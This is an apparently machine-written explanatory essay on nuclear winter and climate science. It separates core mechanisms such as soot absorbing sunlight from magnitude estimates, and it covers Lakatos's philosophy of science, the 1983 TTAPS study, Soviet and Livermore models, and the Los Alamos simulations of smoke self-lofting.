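# Core physics and revisable estimates in nuclear winter and climate science, with a comparison to AI risk claims

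## Mechanisms, estimates and what it means to revise a theory

Nuclear winter is the long cooling of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Global warming is the rise in the Earth's average temperature caused by people adding greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide, to the air. Scientists in both fields study how a disturbance of the atmosphere changes the heat that the planet gains and loses, and they have revised their estimates many times. Some later studies of nuclear war found much milder cooling than the first studies in the 1980s did. Climate scientists took decades to narrow the accepted range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

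Other claims hardly changed in all that time, including that soot absorbs sunlight and that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth sends heat back to space. These are core mechanisms, meaning causal processes whose supporting evidence does not depend on any one estimate of how large their effect is. A magnitude estimate is a number for the size, duration or likelihood of an effect, and it can change while the mechanism remains well supported. The distinction also matters for arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence, which likewise go from proposed mechanisms to numerical estimates.

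### From weapons to crops

Nobody can run a nuclear war as an experiment, so researchers break the problem into separate processes and study each through theory, simulation and comparable events such as forest fires. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes this approach.

The chain starts with how many weapons explode, how powerful they are, how high they are when they explode and what they explode over. A dense city holds far more flammable material than an isolated military base. The flash of heat sets fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings, although rubble can also smother flames. In light wind and on flat ground, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire in which one central column of rising hot air draws in wind from every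 side. This wind limits the fire's spread, but everything flammable inside burns.

Fires make smoke, and the part that matters most for climate is soot, or black carbon, the dark and strongly light-absorbing fraction that comes mainly from flaming combustion. The amount, composition and injection height of the smoke from a given war make up its source term. In its simplest form the amount is a multiplication:

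soot reaching the upper air = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that escapes rain

Several studies assumed that each explosion would burn 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima. Some estimated the amount of fuel from population density, while others surveyed what particular cities contain. Because the five factors are multiplied together, if each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 32.

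How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, is roughly ten to fifteen kilometres deep over most of the globe and holds nearly all the weather. Rain clears smoke from it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above, particles can stay for years because there is almost no rain and the air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing (US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, 2025). The same mass of soot can therefore cause a brief regional haze or a lasting global one. Sunlight may lift soot from the troposphere into the stratosphere by heating it and the air around it. Winds carry the soot that stays aloft around the hemisphere and eventually beyond it.

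Physicists describe the resulting loss of light with absorption optical depth, written τ. If sunlight of intensity I₀ enters a smoke layer from directly overhead, the intensity that leaves the bottom is

I = I₀ e^(−τ)

so an optical depth of 1 lets through about 37% of the light, 2 about 14%, and 3 about 5%. As a rough example, take 5 teragrams of soot (a teragram, Tg, is a million tonnes) and spread it evenly over the whole Earth. That leaves about a hundredth of a gram above each square metre. A gram of soot intercepts about as much visible light as an opaque screen of seven square metres, which gives an optical depth of 0.07 and a loss of some 7% of the overhead beam. Thirty times as much soot raises the optical depth to 2.1 and the loss to 88%, only about thirteen times the darkening. A revised soot figure does not carry over to the climate in simple proportion.

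With less sunlight, the land cools within days or weeks and the oceans much more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and crops lose light, warmth and water at the same time. The review by Scouras and colleagues does not go beyond the climate effects. Predicting harvests and famine is harder because they also depend on plant physiology, trade and government decisions. Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper that launched the subject, makes the same distinction in the abstract of a lecture at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026). He writes that deaths from blast and burns are relatively easy to compute, but that deaths from environmental change are difficult to predict.

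### From emissions to temperature

Warming starts with emissions, mostly from coal, oil and gas. Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide emitted each year and the rest accumulates in the air, so its concentration keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what they absorb. In 2025 carbon dioxide was 53% above its pre-industrial level and methane was 166% above, according to Climate.us' *Highlights from ‘State of the Climate in 2025’* (2026).

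A higher concentration of carbon dioxide produces a radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed by an outside cause and measured in watts per square metre. Less infrared radiation escapes to space while the incoming sunlight stays the same, so the planet gains heat until its surface has warmed enough to restore the balance. Stratospheric soot also produces a forcing, but it keeps sunlight from reaching the surface.

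The first warming sets off further changes, called feedbacks, which amplify or damp it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. (After a nuclear war the ice feedback would run the other way, with spreading snow deepening the cold.) If each degree of warming brings a further fraction f of a degree through feedbacks, and that increment brings its own, the total comes to

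final warming = warming without feedbacks ÷ (1 − f)

The feedbacks multiply the original warming by 2 at f = 0.5, by 2.5 at f = 0.6 and by 3.3 at f = 0.7. Modest uncertainty about how strong the feedbacks are therefore produces large uncertainty about the temperature, even when nobody doubts that they amplify the warming.

Scientists can observe this chain as it operates. The dataset for *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) has separate series for emissions, concentrations, forcing, the Earth's energy imbalance and temperature. In the paper, Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming by 2025 at 1.37 °C, according to a notice from the journal *Earth System Science Data* (2026). Scientists have no such record for nuclear winter and must rely on evidence about its separate links.

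### What a mechanism settles

The two chains divide into mechanisms and estimates in much the same way:

| Link | Core mechanism | Magnitude estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke to lost sunlight | Soot absorbs visible light | Teragrams of soot that a given war would produce |
| Height to duration | Particles above the rain stay aloft far longer | How high the smoke rises and how many years it lasts |
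| Carbon dioxide to forcing | Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation | Watts per square metre for a given rise in concentration |
| Forcing to temperature | Water vapour and melting ice amplify warming | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide |

A study's headline figure can depend on an input that the study did not set out to test. Ranjithkumar and colleagues recently simulated a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. As Piacente reported in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (2026), they started with 5 Tg of black carbon already in the stratosphere so that their results could be compared with other studies of limited nuclear war that use the same amount. They found average cooling of about 1 °C in the northern hemisphere in the first year, with up to 5 °C in Russia, and disturbances lasting about six years. These results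 assume the 5 Tg, and whether such a war would put that much black carbon in the stratosphere is a question for fire science. A different amount would change the estimated cooling without changing the physics of absorption.

If city fires sent very little soot into the stratosphere, the soot would still absorb sunlight, but there would be no nuclear winter. Each core mechanism explains only one step in the causal chain, and the final effect can be small even if every step is sound. So a defender who answers every lower estimate with "the mechanism is sound" is right about the mechanism but hasn't shown that the effect would be large. Estimates of global warming are less exposed to this problem because instruments measure greenhouse gas concentrations directly, and much of the remaining uncertainty concerns feedbacks. For nuclear war, there is already large uncertainty about the fires and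 their smoke, near the start of the chain, and it carries through to every later estimate.

### Lakatos on saving a theory

If scientists may change a theory's numbers and keep its mechanism, they might be able to protect any theory from refutation. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, addressed this general problem in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. His older colleague Karl Popper had argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Lakatos stressed that no observation refutes a theory by itself, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments, starting conditions and the absence of outside disturbance. When a prediction fails, scientists can blame any of these assumptions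 instead of the theory. Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, rather than single theories.

A programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust instead. The hard core of Newton's programme was his laws of motion and gravitation. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from its predicted path, they kept the laws and adjusted the belt by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. No such planet existed, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

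The two moves looked alike when astronomers made them, so Lakatos judged a change by what it leads to. A programme is progressive if each new version adds a novel, testable prediction and observation confirms some of these predictions now and then. Otherwise it is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a prediction counts as novel only if neither rival programmes nor conventional wisdom already supplied it.

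Lakatos used "ad hoc" as a criticism in three senses. In the first, a change predicts nothing new, as when Molière's stage doctors explain that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In the second, it makes new predictions but all of them fail, as happened with the proposed planet Vulcan. In the third, it may predict correctly but does not come from the research programme's own ideas. His example was Max Planck's 1900 radiation formula, which was correct, so this third sense concerns how a result arose more than whether to believe it. In ordinary scientific argument, "ad hoc" usually has one of the first two senses and describes a change made only to save a claim from contrary evidence, with no new testable prediction that is confirmed.

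These verdicts can be premature. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, judged that the environmentalist programme, which attributed differences in average IQ between groups to environment, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmentalist programme moved ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the episode as an embarrassment, but one that Lakatos's theory allows for, since he insisted that a degenerating programme can recover.

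A hard core is easy to confuse with a core mechanism. In Lakatos's account, the hard core is "irrefutable" because the programme's members have decided to blame every failed prediction on other assumptions. He added that a core develops slowly, through trial and error, and that scientists may have to abandon it once the programme stops anticipating new facts. A core mechanism, by contrast, is accepted because it has passed tests it could have failed. Anyone can measure how much light passes through soot, and a critic who expects no nuclear winter will get the same reading as someone who expects one.

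The claims in a theory's hard core are not always the ones that have been tested. Researchers might treat "a nuclear war would bring a climatic catastrophe" as their hard core and change their assumptions about the fires, the fuel or the targets whenever a calculation gave a mild result. The claim would then be poorly tested because they had protected it. A tested mechanism may also be in nobody's hard core, because all sides accept it and no one needs to defend it. Calling a claim central to a field therefore doesn't show whether it has survived a test or its supporters have shielded it from one. To tell which, one has to check what changed in each revision, what stayed, and on what evidence.

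## The first nuclear winter calculation, 1982 to 1984

In 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences devoted an issue of its journal *Ambio* to the consequences of nuclear war. It asked two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz and John Birks of the University of Colorado, to write about the atmosphere. At the time, researchers worried mostly that nitrogen oxides from large fireballs would destroy ozone. Crutzen and Birks thought that a war fought with the smaller warheads then coming into use would do little direct harm to the ozone layer, and that the fires would do more harm. Their article, *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*, is reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch (2016), *Paul J. Crutzen*.

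Crutzen and Birks assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together, and estimated the smoke in two ways. Calculating from the weight of the wood and the quarter of it that wildfires usually consume gave 400 Tg, and scaling up the known output of American wildfires gave 200 Tg. Rain would remove the smoke within five to ten days, but the fires would burn for two months and keep replacing it. At any moment, half the northern hemisphere would have between 0.1 and 0.5 grams of smoke above each square metre, enough to cut summer sunlight at noon by a factor of between 2 and 150. The amount of smoke was uncertain by a factor of five and its dimming power by a factor of about two. Because light falls exponentially as smoke increases, together these made the estimate of darkness uncertain by a factor of seventy-five.

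They did not quantify the smoke from cities because they lacked the information, though they thought it might be "enormously important". They also did not calculate a temperature. They reasoned that a dark layer would absorb sunlight that normally heats the ground, which would probably change land temperatures and winds, but about climate "little can be said with confidence". They thought lasting climatic change was unlikely because the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 had put a comparable mass of particles into the air and affected global temperatures for only a few years. However, they cautioned that volcanic particles and smoke have different physical properties.

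### Inside the TTAPS model

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan were already reassessing the effects of the dust that nuclear explosions would raise. A 1975 Academy study had concluded, by analogy with volcanoes, that this dust would not matter much. When the group heard about the smoke, they added it to their study, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*. Some of them had studied dust storms on Mars and then applied the same methods to volcanic dust on Earth. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, reported that their calculated coolings after eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

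Turco, Toon and colleagues published the results as *Nuclear Winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. Scientists call the paper TTAPS, after its authors' initials. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. The team had already announced its findings at a Washington conference on 31 October and 1 November. Reason's sceptical article *Nuclear Winter* (1985) drew attention to the publicity that came before the journal paper.

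Turco and colleagues linked a set of war scenarios to a model of the particles and a model of temperature. The scenarios ranged from 100 to 25,000 megatons, a megaton being the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT. In the baseline war, about 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it over urban and industrial targets. The physicists Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman set out the inputs in a review for *Physics Today*. The table follows Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees* (1985), with the units converted:

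| Where | Area burned (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share turned into fine smoke | Share left after rain | Smoke (Tg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Inner cities | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

Smouldering fires raise the total from 210 to about 225 Tg. More than half of that total comes from the outer cities, for which data on fuel and smoke were sparse. When Levi and Rothman combined their ranges for each factor, they got a total of anywhere from 4 to 318 Tg.

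The particle model followed the smoke and dust as they sank, mixed vertically and washed out. Turco and his colleagues chose the heights at which the smoke entered the air, and in the model sunlight could not lift it higher. They calculated temperature with a radiative-convective model, which balances sunlight, infrared radiation and rising warm air at each level of a single vertical column. That column represented the whole northern hemisphere, with the smoke spread evenly over it from the start. It had no seasons and no winds to carry smoke or heat sideways. Its surface was all land, with no oceans, and stored practically no heat.

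Levi and Rothman's figures also show how dark it would get. By their estimate, each gram of this smoke absorbs as much light as a black screen of two square metres. This is less than for soot alone, because smoke is only partly soot. Spread over the hemisphere, the 210 Tg has an absorption optical depth of about 1.6, which lets through 20% of the light when the sun is directly overhead. The sun is usually lower, and at 30 degrees above the horizon its light passes through twice as much smoke, so only 4% gets through.

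### What the calculation gave

*Nuclear winter* gives similar figures in its abstract. For many wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In the baseline war, the temperature fell by 30 to 35 °C within about three weeks and was still below normal after a year. The smoke cools the ground because it absorbs sunlight high up but lets most of the ground's infrared radiation escape, the reverse of a greenhouse gas.

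Turco's group separated the effects of smoke and dust by simulating wars with only one or the other. With dust alone, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C but was still several degrees low after 300 days. With smoke alone, it recovered sooner than in the baseline. Smoke therefore accounted for the depth of the cold and dust for much of its duration, because the group had put most of the smoke in the rainy troposphere and much of the fine dust in the stratosphere.

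The all-land planet exaggerated the cold. The authors used a separate run with an ocean surface to estimate that real temperature drops would be about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller on coasts. The column also started from an annual average temperature, well below that of a continental summer, so the same drop after a July war would leave a higher temperature than the headline figure.

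The abstract of the 1983 paper calls the results "necessarily imprecise" because of the wide range of possible wars and the uncertainty in physical parameters. It calls it probable that the "first-order effects are serious", but most of its other claims are about what could happen. Smoke and dust "may" cause subfreezing temperatures, and light levels "can be reduced". The abstract also hedges its most startling claim, that the yield needed for major climatic effects "may be very low". According to the calculation, about 100 megatons on city centres could bring months of subfreezing temperatures on land. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by Turco, Toon and colleagues, likewise called the 1983 numbers first-order estimates.

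### Sagan's threshold

Sagan drew more from that last result in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay in the winter 1983–84 issue of the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that there were signs of a "very rough threshold" for severe climatic effects, at a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield bursts on the ground. Added particles would have only minor effects until the threshold was reached, after which the effects would grow rapidly. A footnote put the threshold for smoke at about 100 Tg, injected more or less at once. From this he reached the "apparently inescapable conclusion" that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals, then nearly 50,000 weapons, below the level that could conceivably cause a climatic catastrophe, which meant keeping a small percentage of their strategic weapons.

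Sagan had opened the essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than other claims do, and he listed uncertainties in both directions. Winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C. But smoke in the dry upper troposphere might last longer than the model allowed, and a warm smoke layer over cold ground would suppress the vertical mixing that brings particles down. He left all of these effects out of the discussion that followed. He wrote that the calculations could not be "assured prognostications", yet he also wrote that TTAPS "demonstrates" that severe and prolonged cold "would follow" a nuclear war, which is much firmer than the wording in *Science*.

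The threshold depended heavily on the 100-megaton case, in which 1,000 bombs of 100 kilotons each burn only city centres. This war has a fiftieth of the baseline's explosive power but makes 60% as much smoke. Levi and Rothman found that it assumed twice the baseline's fuel per unit of area, twice the share of a city that counts as its centre, and more than twice the share of burned fuel that stays aloft as smoke. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline inputs would have given. Sagan's notes to his table, however, show the smoke share tripled and the fuel unchanged. The two accounts also differ about how many cities would have to burn. Sagan described the burning centres of 100 major cities, while Levi and Rothman calculated that the area came to a tenth of the built-up land of about 1,000 cities, nearly every city in the developed world with more than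 100,000 people.

If 1,000 bombs produce 135 Tg of smoke, reaching Sagan's 100 Tg threshold takes about 740 bombs. With the baseline inputs, it takes about 7,400, assuming there are enough cities to burn. Light declines smoothly as smoke is added, so the physics of absorption doesn't supply a threshold either. Livermore's scientists later expected mainly regional effects below about 50 Tg and widespread ones above 300 Tg, with the outcome in between depending on the smoke's height, the season and many other factors.

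One can defend Sagan's policy by arguing that it needed only the possibility of catastrophe. His word was "conceivably", and someone who wants to rule out a disaster should use the pessimistic inputs. This is a fair argument for smaller arsenals, but it doesn't determine how small they should be. A treaty that allows a few hundred weapons is very different from one that allows several thousand, and the choice between them depended on guesses about fuel and smoke.

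### Moscow and Livermore

Sagan reported half a dozen confirming calculations and thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations". Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had run a general circulation model, which simulates the atmosphere in three dimensions, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They began presenting the results in August 1983. A Soviet journal received their paper on 21 September, three months before TTAPS came out, and published it in 1984 as *Об одном вычислительном эксперименте, моделирующем климатические последствия ядерной войны* ("On a computational experiment modelling the climatic consequences of nuclear war").

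The most detailed account of Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's model is Goure (1986), *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, written for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. Goure regarded much of the Soviet work as propaganda, but he credited the model with the first three-dimensional view of a nuclear winter and with an ocean whose temperature could change. The model was coarse, with two layers of air and grid boxes of 12 by 15 degrees. Its assumptions about the war and the smoke came from Western work. Aleksandrov had a TTAPS draft by April 1983, and he and Stenchikov chose a 10,000-megaton war and Crutzen and Birks's figure of a million square kilometres of burning forest.

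The Soviet modellers also misused the TTAPS figure for optical depth, which covered both the light that smoke absorbs and the light it scatters. They treated all of it as absorption, which overstated the absorption about threefold. Goure reports that Michael MacCracken of Livermore estimated this was equivalent to putting 1,000 Tg of smoke into the air instead of 225. A second Soviet model, which Georgy Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg based on their studies of Martian dust storms, also used Western figures for the smoke. None of this depends on Goure's view of Soviet motives. Because both Soviet models used Western smoke figures, they could test the Western climate modelling but couldn't confirm the smoke estimates.

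MacCracken had produced his own estimates in August 1983. The new groups at Livermore, in Moscow and at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado had kept most of the earlier assumptions about the amount and type of smoke. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, from MacCracken's laboratory, calls their qualitative agreement with TTAPS "somewhat deceptive" for that reason, and because the winds under so much smoke needed fresh study. The Colorado group's paper, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984), started from a smoke layer with an absorption optical depth of 3 and found that continental interiors would freeze within days.

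The early multidimensional models also had gaps. Levi and Rothman describe two that held the soot in place while it changed the winds, and one that let normal winds spread the soot. None let the smoke alter the rainfall that removes it. These models could still have shown that the cold was an artefact of TTAPS's single-column model, which had no oceans, but they didn't. Average cooling over land was well below the TTAPS maximum, but the centres of continents cooled by similar amounts. By 1984, then, the claim that smoke would cool the land had been tested and had held up, but there had been hardly any test of how much smoke a war would produce.

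### Mechanism and magnitude in the texts of 1983

These texts make three claims about mechanism: smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight, the ground beneath it cools, and land cools much more than the sea. The evidence for them didn't depend on TTAPS. In September 1950, smoke from more than 100 forest fires in western Canada drifted over the eastern United States. Crutzen and Birks cite measurements in Washington, DC, where sunlight fell by half under a cloudless sky. Levi and Rothman cite an estimate that the smoke lowered daytime temperatures there by several degrees.

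Atmospheric nuclear tests are weaker evidence. Hundreds of megatons exploded before 1963 without detectable cooling. Sagan attributed this to the tests being spread over many years and taking place over desert, coral and tundra, where they set no fires. His explanation answers an objection to nuclear winter, but the absence of cooling doesn't support the theory, because someone who doubted it would also have expected no cooling.

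The figures for smoke, light, temperature and duration were all estimates of magnitude, and so was the threshold. The claim that the effects would probably be "serious" is also an estimate of magnitude, even without a number, because it is true only if the fires put enough smoke high enough in the atmosphere. The phrase "nuclear winter" describes both a physical process and how cold the result would be, so a critic who doubts the −25 °C estimate can seem to be denying that smoke blocks the sun.

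Later summaries also differ from the original texts. NASA's catalogue entry for Turco and colleagues describes 100 megatons as "sufficient to plunge" the summer hemisphere below freezing, where their own abstract uses "can create". Scouras and colleagues summarise TTAPS as a study of sooty smoke lofted into the stratosphere, but Sagan's essay lists "obscuring smoke in the troposphere" and "obscuring dust in the stratosphere", with only some soot from firestorms reaching the stratosphere. Crutzen and Birks had speculated in 1982 that sunlight might heat the smoke and make it rise, but the TTAPS model did not include this effect, and the last, prolonged part of its simulated winter came mostly from dust.

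## How sunlight heats smoke and lifts it

Soot particles are so small that they pass the heat they absorb from sunlight to the surrounding air almost at once. The warmed air expands, becomes lighter than the clear air beside it and rises with the soot still in it, while clear air nearby sinks to take its place. Jones and Malone (1985), in *An Overview of Climatic Aspects of Nuclear Winter*, describe this process, which researchers call self-lofting and which the TTAPS model left out. Smoke lasts much longer above the rain, so a few extra kilometres of height can prolong the cold more than doubling the amount of smoke would.

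### Why the ground cools

The ground cools under smoke because soot blocks sunlight much better than it blocks infrared radiation. In their 1990 review, Turco and colleagues estimate that soot absorbs visible light about ten times as strongly as the infrared the ground gives off. Some laboratory measurements of urban smoke suggested thirty times.

A calculation with a single layer of smoke shows why this ratio matters. Let S be the incoming sunlight, a the share of it that the smoke absorbs, and e the share of the ground's infrared that the smoke absorbs. The layer sends half of its heat up and half down. Once gains and losses balance,

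infrared given off by the ground = S × (2 − a) ÷ (2 − e)

The ground cools only if smoke absorbs a larger fraction of sunlight (a) than of infrared (e). If the fractions are equal, the ground's temperature doesn't change. An absorption optical depth of 1 in visible light makes a equal to 0.63, and a tenth of that depth in the infrared makes e about 0.1. The ground then emits 28% less infrared. Because this emission varies with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the temperature falls by about 8%, or a little over 20 °C.

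This simple calculation leaves out winds, oceans, clouds and the air's greenhouse gases. Turco and colleagues report that three-dimensional models gave an average July cooling of about 13 °C on land between 30 and 70 degrees north at the same optical depth. The simple calculation gets the direction of the temperature change right and its size roughly right.

Forest fires have tested this part of the theory outdoors. In September 1987, smoke from fires in Oregon and California lay over the Klamath River valley for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20 °C below normal. Smoke from Canadian fires in 1982 lowered daytime temperatures in the north-central United States by 1.5 to 4 °C, and smoke from Chinese fires in 1987 lowered them in Alaska by 2 to 6 °C. Turco and colleagues report that the lowest night temperatures hardly changed in any of these cases. This is evidence that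 the smoke cooled the ground by blocking sunlight, since a mass of cold air would have made the nights colder too.

Small amounts of soot do not always cool the surface. A thin layer close to the ground can warm it slightly, as Arctic haze does, because the heat the soot absorbs stays near the surface. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, found a larger exception in a climate model. They simulated the release of either 12 or 24 Tg of black carbon over the United States and Russia in January. Both amounts cooled the Earth at first. The following summer, the average surface temperature was 0.36 °C above normal in the 12 Tg case and 0.10 °C below normal in the 24 Tg case. Both cases then turned cold again.

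The larger amount cut sunlight at the surface that summer by 27 watts per square metre, against 13 for the smaller amount, but in both cases the warmed air sent about 6 extra watts per square metre of infrared down to the ground. The ground also lost less heat through evaporation and rising air. Cheung and colleagues think the extra infrared came mainly from soot still in the lower atmosphere, possibly with help from water vapour. The study is a preprint based on one model that represents the stratosphere coarsely, and its authors ask for tests in other models. The result is consistent with the physics of absorption, but it means that smoke cools the ground only when there is enough of it and it lies high enough.

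### Soot compared with dust and volcanic sulphate

Volcanic eruptions also cool the ground, mostly through sulphate droplets. Like mineral dust, these droplets mainly scatter sunlight. Some of the light goes back to space, so less reaches the ground, but little heat stays in the layer. Jones and Malone conclude that volcanic particles therefore hardly change the temperature structure of the atmosphere and do not lift themselves.

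Turco and colleagues estimate that about 10 Tg of pure soot would significantly disturb the Earth's energy balance, while it might take 100 Tg of a purely scattering material to do the same. Soot also falls out more slowly than volcanic sulphate because its particles are smaller. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) gives typical radii of 0.1 micrometres for soot and 0.5 for the sulphate.

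These differences weaken the comparison with Krakatoa, which Crutzen and Birks used in 1982 as a reason to doubt lasting climatic change. Volcanic particles would absorb less sunlight than an equal mass of smoke, stay lower and come down sooner. Jones and Malone also warn against the opposite use of the comparison, which is to estimate the cooling from a nuclear war by scaling the cooling after a great eruption by megatons.

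### From absorbed watts to kilometres of height

Suppose that a smoke layer absorbs 100 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and is 100 hectopascals thick. Meteorologists often give a layer's thickness as the difference in pressure between its bottom and its top, because that difference gives the weight of the air inside. The pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hectopascals, so this layer holds about a tenth of the atmosphere, or roughly a tonne of air above each square metre. If F is the absorbed power, g the acceleration due to gravity, c the specific heat of air and Δp the thickness in pascals, then

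heating rate = F × g ÷ (c × Δp) = 100 × 9.8 ÷ (1,004 × 10,000) ≈ 0.0001 °C per second

which is about 8.4 °C per day. It takes very little soot. At 50 degrees north in July, the sun supplies about 460 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere on a 24-hour average. To absorb 100 of them, the layer needs an optical depth of about 0.25, or less than 0.04 grams of soot for each tonne of air.

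Rising air expands and cools by 9.8 °C per kilometre. In the lower stratosphere the temperature is roughly the same at every height, so air that gains 8.4 °C can rise about 0.86 kilometres before it is no warmer than its surroundings. In the troposphere the surrounding air also gets colder with height, typically by about 6.5 °C per kilometre, so rising smoke loses only 3.3 °C per kilometre relative to its surroundings. A day's heating could lift it about 2.6 kilometres there.

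Actual smoke would rise more slowly because warmer air loses more heat as infrared, and mixing with clean air spreads the remaining heat over more mass. For smoke to rise, clear air must also be able to sink. If smoke covered a whole region evenly, the absorbed energy would mostly warm the smoke instead of lifting it.

The heating also suppresses rain. Rain forms when moist air rises and cools, and the air keeps rising only while it is warmer than its surroundings. Under a smoke cloud the ground is cold and the air above is hot, so rising air soon meets warmer air and stops. The tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere, normally lies above the smoke but can re-form below it. Rain then can't reach the smoke, even if the smoke has hardly moved.

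Both processes take time, and rain starts to remove smoke on the first day. Suppose smoke has to climb 6 kilometres to escape and rain removes it with an e-folding time of 5.5 days, meaning that every 5.5 days about 37% of the remaining smoke is left. If the smoke climbs 2.6 kilometres a day, it escapes in 2.3 days and about 65% survives. With a quarter of the heating, it needs more than nine days and about 18% survives. These figures ignore everything that slows the climb, but they show why a moderate change in heating can greatly change how much smoke remains.

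### The Los Alamos simulations

Robert Malone and his co-workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated whether sunlight would lift the smoke before rain washed it out. They reported the results in *Science* in 1985, in *Influence of solar heating and precipitation scavenging on the simulated lifetime*, and more fully in Malone, Auer and colleagues (1986), *Nuclear winter: Three-dimensional simulations*. Earlier studies had removed smoke at a fixed rate, based on how long particles last in normal air. In the Los Alamos model, winds carried the smoke, the smoke absorbed sunlight and changed the winds, and rainfall computed by the model washed the smoke out.

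According to Robock and colleagues, Malone's group made eight 40-day runs of the model, which had 20 levels up to a height of 32 kilometres. *Atmospheric Perturbations of Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Malone, 1985) describes the main cases, in which 170 Tg of smoke entered the air over the United States, Europe and the western Soviet Union, half of it in the first two days and the rest by the seventh. In the "low" cases, the smoke started between 2 and 5 kilometres up. The other cases spread it evenly from the ground to 9 kilometres, as a National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended. The group ran both sets of cases for January and July.

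For comparison, they released 170 Tg of an imaginary material that the winds moved and the rain removed in the same way as smoke, but that absorbed no sunlight. Any difference between the two had to come from solar heating. The imaginary material had an e-folding time of 5 to 6 days, which agrees with observations of particles in the lower troposphere. This is evidence that the model's rain removed particles at a realistic rate in normal air, but there were no observations to check the rate in air full of smoke.

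In July the smoke heated the air by as much as 50 to 80 °C above normal. The tropopause, normally at 10 to 12 kilometres, re-formed at about 5 kilometres, with nearly all the rain below it and most of the remaining smoke above. Rain removed a lot of smoke in the first two weeks but very little afterwards. After three weeks there was about ten times as much smoke as non-absorbing material, and after about 40 days roughly 35% of the original smoke was still airborne. If the smoke had decayed with an e-folding time of 5 to 6 days, less than half a percent would have been left by then.

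In January the sun was weaker and more of the smoke came down. After three weeks there was three times as much smoke as non-absorbing material. After six weeks, about 15% of the deep layer and 5% of the low one remained. Smoke reached the southern hemisphere in July, but very little did in January.

This made the cold last longer but no deeper. Late in the first week of the July run, large parts of North America and Eurasia were at least 15 °C colder than normal, and in the sixth week the northern continents were still 5 to 15 °C colder. Adding the heating and lifting of smoke, a mechanism everyone accepted, led Jones and Malone to expect smaller typical temperature drops than those in TTAPS but a slower recovery.

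After day 15, the amount of smoke in the July runs fell so slowly that 40 days of simulation could give only a lower limit on its lifetime. Turco and colleagues reported in 1990 a lifetime of about a year for the surviving smoke in simulations of July wars. The model also stopped at 32 kilometres, so smoke could not rise any higher. Robock and colleagues argue that this made lifetimes artificially short. In their own model, which extended to 80 kilometres, smoke stayed aloft for years.

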